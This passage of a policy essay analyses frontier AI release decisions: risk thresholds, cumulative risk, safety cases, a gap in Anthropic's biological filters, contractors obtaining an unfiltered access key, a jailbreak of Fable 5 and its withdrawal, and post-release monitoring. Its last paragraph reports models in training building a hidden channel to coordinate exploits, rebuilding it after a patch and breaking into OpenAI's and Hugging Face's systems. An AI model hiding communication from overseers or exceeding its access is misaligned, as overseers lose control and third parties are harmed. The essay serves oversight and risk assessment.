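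The limit of 0.1 points is a risk threshold, a stated amount of risk that a developer will not exceed. Most company frameworks instead rely on capability thresholds. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

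In the example, assuming 1.5 attempts a year, a model without safeguards would reach the limit once it raised a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.133%. The company could therefore require safeguards for any model that improves an attacker's chances by a third or more. If the model attracted no extra attackers, the company could set the threshold at double the original chance of success. A capability threshold derived this way needs revising whenever the facts about attackers change, even if the company's tolerance for risk stays the same.

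Estimates of catastrophic risk often span too wide a range to compare directly with a risk threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report gives a risk of catastrophe from novel weapons of 1 in 50 per decade at the high end and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000, a 400-fold difference. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade would fall between them, so a company could defend either releasing or withholding a model by choosing which estimate to use. Mowshowitz finds even the high figure suspiciously low.

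A company can also change its capability thresholds. Anthropic changed the one for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, saying the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about. It released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the old threshold covered models able to "significantly help" attackers, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

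The new wording may well describe the main bottleneck better. Mowshowitz accepts it as a reasonable primary scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. He expects developers to modify any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses. He thinks they should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a release is pending. A developer could partly answer this objection by applying both the old and new wording to the next model and publishing both results.

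A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore required stronger safeguards for the model's release. The decision then depended on how well those safeguards would work, which the capability result could not show.

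### How acceptable releases add up

A limit on added risk applies to one release at a time. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each may add up to 0.1 points to the yearly risk that exists when it decides. In this invented case, each adds 0.08:

| Release | Risk before | Added | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.08 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 0.18% | 0.08 | 0.26% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.08 | 0.34% |
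| 4 | 0.34% | 0.08 | 0.42% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 0.08 | 0.50% |

Every developer follows the rule, yet the yearly risk rises to five times what it was. A cap of 0.3% on the total would have stopped the third release. But the third developer might be the most careful of the five, and if it doesn't release its model, the two models already released still leave the risk at 0.26%. A cap on total risk is fair and effective only if someone can enforce it on all developers, including those that have already released models.

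Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether a rival's risk is unavoidable depends on who is deciding. Two companies can each treat the other's model as beyond their control, but a regulator could restrict both. A government could therefore avoid much of the risk that companies subtract as background.

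Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. A company choosing between two filters, or between hosting a model and publishing its weights, needs to know how much each option would change the risk. It needs the industry-wide total to judge whether the overall risk is tolerable. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk from its models even when its marginal contribution is small. If every developer reported both figures relative to the same fixed year, a government could see the total rising before it had to decide which developer's release to stop.

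### Putting the argument in a safety case

A safety case makes it easier to see how a release decision depends on evidence from different layers. The company states a main claim, such as "this release adds no more than 0.1 points of yearly risk", breaks it into smaller claims about attackers, filters and defences, and gives evidence for each. If a test later shows that 20% of attackers get past the filters, a reader can tell which smaller claim has failed and whether the main claim can still hold.

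OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making AI hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before its release. These are sensible points for a review because a model's users and access change at each one, even if the model stays the same.

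Anthropic's policy sets a similar standard without using the name. For known weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that use or theft of a model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic prefers this to a fixed list of controls, which it found too rigid. But "strong" and "significantly" leave much to judgement, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to find its own argument strong.

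An outside reviewer can challenge the claims in a safety case more easily than those its writers never thought to include. For example, the claim "Our filters block dangerous requests" supports a release only if the requests pass through the filters, and for eleven months requests from many of Anthropic's contractors did not pass through them.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic first released models with its stronger biological filters in May 2025. In August 2026, it disclosed that until April those filters had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the attackers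 in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons.

A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged exchanges, so nobody could find the gap from the usual logs. In its February report, Anthropic had rated the risk from known weapons as very low while the gap was open, and had not considered the feedback platforms.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything people had written on the platforms during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors testing the model's safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts of such tests. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

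That is fairly reassuring, although it depends on whether Claude flagged the right transcripts. The random sample was also small. All thirty transcripts in it were clean, but about one in ten of the others could still be worrying. An attacker would have had good reason to take a testing job, and Anthropic says a malicious person could probably have got one before April 2026.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but still revised its rating for February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's safety verdict. Anthropic said the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

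Finding a gap in the safeguards can justify a higher risk estimate even if there is no sign that anyone misused it. Suppose an assessor had thought there was a 10% chance of some unknown gap, and that such a gap would make the risk ten times as high. The average risk is then 1.9 times what it would be with no gaps. If one long-lasting gap turns up, the assessor might reasonably put the chance of another at 30%, which raises the average to 3.7 times. The known gap may be closed and harmless, but the estimate still nearly doubles because the assessor has learned how easily the company can miss one. Mowshowitz also thinks this is the right thing to worry about.

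No capability test could have found the fault, and neither could an ordinary test of the filters, because the filters might work perfectly wherever they ran. Assessors need to test separately whether the filters run on every access route. Staff could send a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through each route every day and check that the filters stopped it. They could also compare the number of exchanges on each route with the number of filter decisions, which would make it hard to overlook a platform with 400,000 exchanges a day and no decisions.

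In a second incident, contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

### When wider evidence becomes an excuse

The main argument against widening the assessment is that uncertain evidence about people and society can become an excuse for release. A developer that wants to go ahead might assume that half as many people will attack, that they will be half as likely to succeed, and that a response will avert half of the remaining harm. Each assumption could be defensible on its own, but together they cut the estimated harm to an eighth. An assessor who favors release has fewer inputs to adjust in a capability test, and outsiders with access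 to the model can repeat the test.

Developers could also rely on old evidence. A novice trial from 2025 is weak evidence of a 2026 model's usefulness, but it might look reassuring in a release document. Even a company willing to publish its mistakes can count a protection that isn't working everywhere, as Anthropic did in its February rating.

Under one possible rule, evidence about people and society could raise a risk estimate at any time, but lower it only after verification. To verify a claim, someone without a stake in the release would have to measure it under current conditions, for the particular threat, and set a date for checking it again. In the hypothetical release, finding that 20% of attackers could get past the filters would raise the estimate immediately, while the planned DNA screening could lower it only after the screening takes effect and someone has tested whether suppliers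 catch realistic orders.

This rule would keep a company from claiming credit for promises, but it has considerable drawbacks. Risk estimates would generally be too high, because the assessor would count unverified bad news but not unverified good news. In the example, if the screening did halve the risk, the company would hold back an acceptable model while it waited for proof. Patients might get treatments later as a result, and security teams might have to work with weaker tools. Some claims about how people will respond to a model are also impossible to verify until people have it.

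The rule could also discourage developers from looking for problems, because any worrying finding would raise the estimate while reassuring findings would need expensive proof. Governments could reduce this effect by paying for independent tests and requiring companies to allow them. The rule also needs a minimum standard of evidence for worrying findings, or an anonymous rumour could hold up a release.

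A milder rule would partly count reductions in risk that nobody has verified. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that screening will halve the added risk of 0.14 points. The average added risk is then 0.105, still over the limit of 0.1. The milder rule wastes less information, but it gives the developer a reason to argue that the chance is 60%, which would bring the average below the limit. The strict rule is easier to enforce and seems better suited to weights that nobody can take back after release. For a hosted model, the developer could use the milder rule for a small first group of users, then require verification before expanding access.

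### Withdrawing a model after release

The ability to withdraw a model is only useful if it works in practice, and Anthropic's was tested unexpectedly in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

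The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, even its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

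This was a fairly good marginal-risk argument. If an attacker can get the same help from an unrestricted model, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop that attack. The help could still be harmful, because the weaker models may already have raised the risk. The comparison also covers only what the researchers demonstrated, while officials had to consider what else the researchers' method might unlock. Anthropic says the method did not unlock any of the model's unique hacking abilities.

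On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

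The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but a developer that can't tell its users apart has to cut off legitimate users along with any attackers. Legitimate users lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and security teams using Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks. A company that had verified its users in advance could have cut off a narrower group. Withdrawal also can't retrieve anything the model has already produced, such as working exploit code.

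The episode was a weak test of how well withdrawing a model would limit a catastrophe, since no attack was known to be under way. The dispute was mostly about how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow flaws would halt nearly all new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet make safeguards that resist every attempt to get round them. It had told users about this limitation when it released Fable 5, but it and the government had not agreed which failures would justify a recall.

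Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. The company promises to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe class as soon as it confirms a jailbreak's severity. The scale could make recalls more predictable. But because the first criterion is relative to existing tools, the same jailbreak would score lower each year as other models improved. None of the four directly measures how well potential victims could defend themselves, so a jailbreak that threatened unpatched hospitals might score the same as one that threatened well-defended banks.

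### What to monitor after release

Catastrophes are too rare for a developer to learn from how often they happen, so it has to monitor the assumptions behind its decision. The company in the example would regularly test whether attackers could get past its filters, look for signs that more people were trying, and check whether suppliers had started screening DNA orders.

Using a model can also reveal previously undetected faults in it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Because only some employees had the model, the company could discover these failures before customers were exposed to them.

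Monitoring requires developers to keep records, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic made customers accept 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. An attacker could spread requests over several months, and investigators would then have only the last 30 days of them unless they had already found a reason to save the earlier ones. A developer has no such records for published weights, so it has to rely on public reports, police and outside researchers.

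Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own programme misses. Mowshowitz notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The Institute's results are therefore a better guide to *f* than a month with few or no reports in the company's reporting system.

CSIS recommends that agencies buying frontier systems require reassessment when a model's performance changes materially. Material changes in users, safeguards or defences should also prompt reassessment. If a company connects the model to laboratory equipment, or a large DNA supplier stops screening, the original estimate is out of date.

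Developers should also decide in advance what to do if a problem returns after they have fixed it. According to CSIS's timeline, OpenAI discovered weeks before the Hugging Face breach that models in training were using shared infrastructure as a channel to coordinate exploits. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated the channel, and they later used it while breaking into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI might have prevented the breach if it had been checking for the channel and had a rule to halt training when it reappeared.
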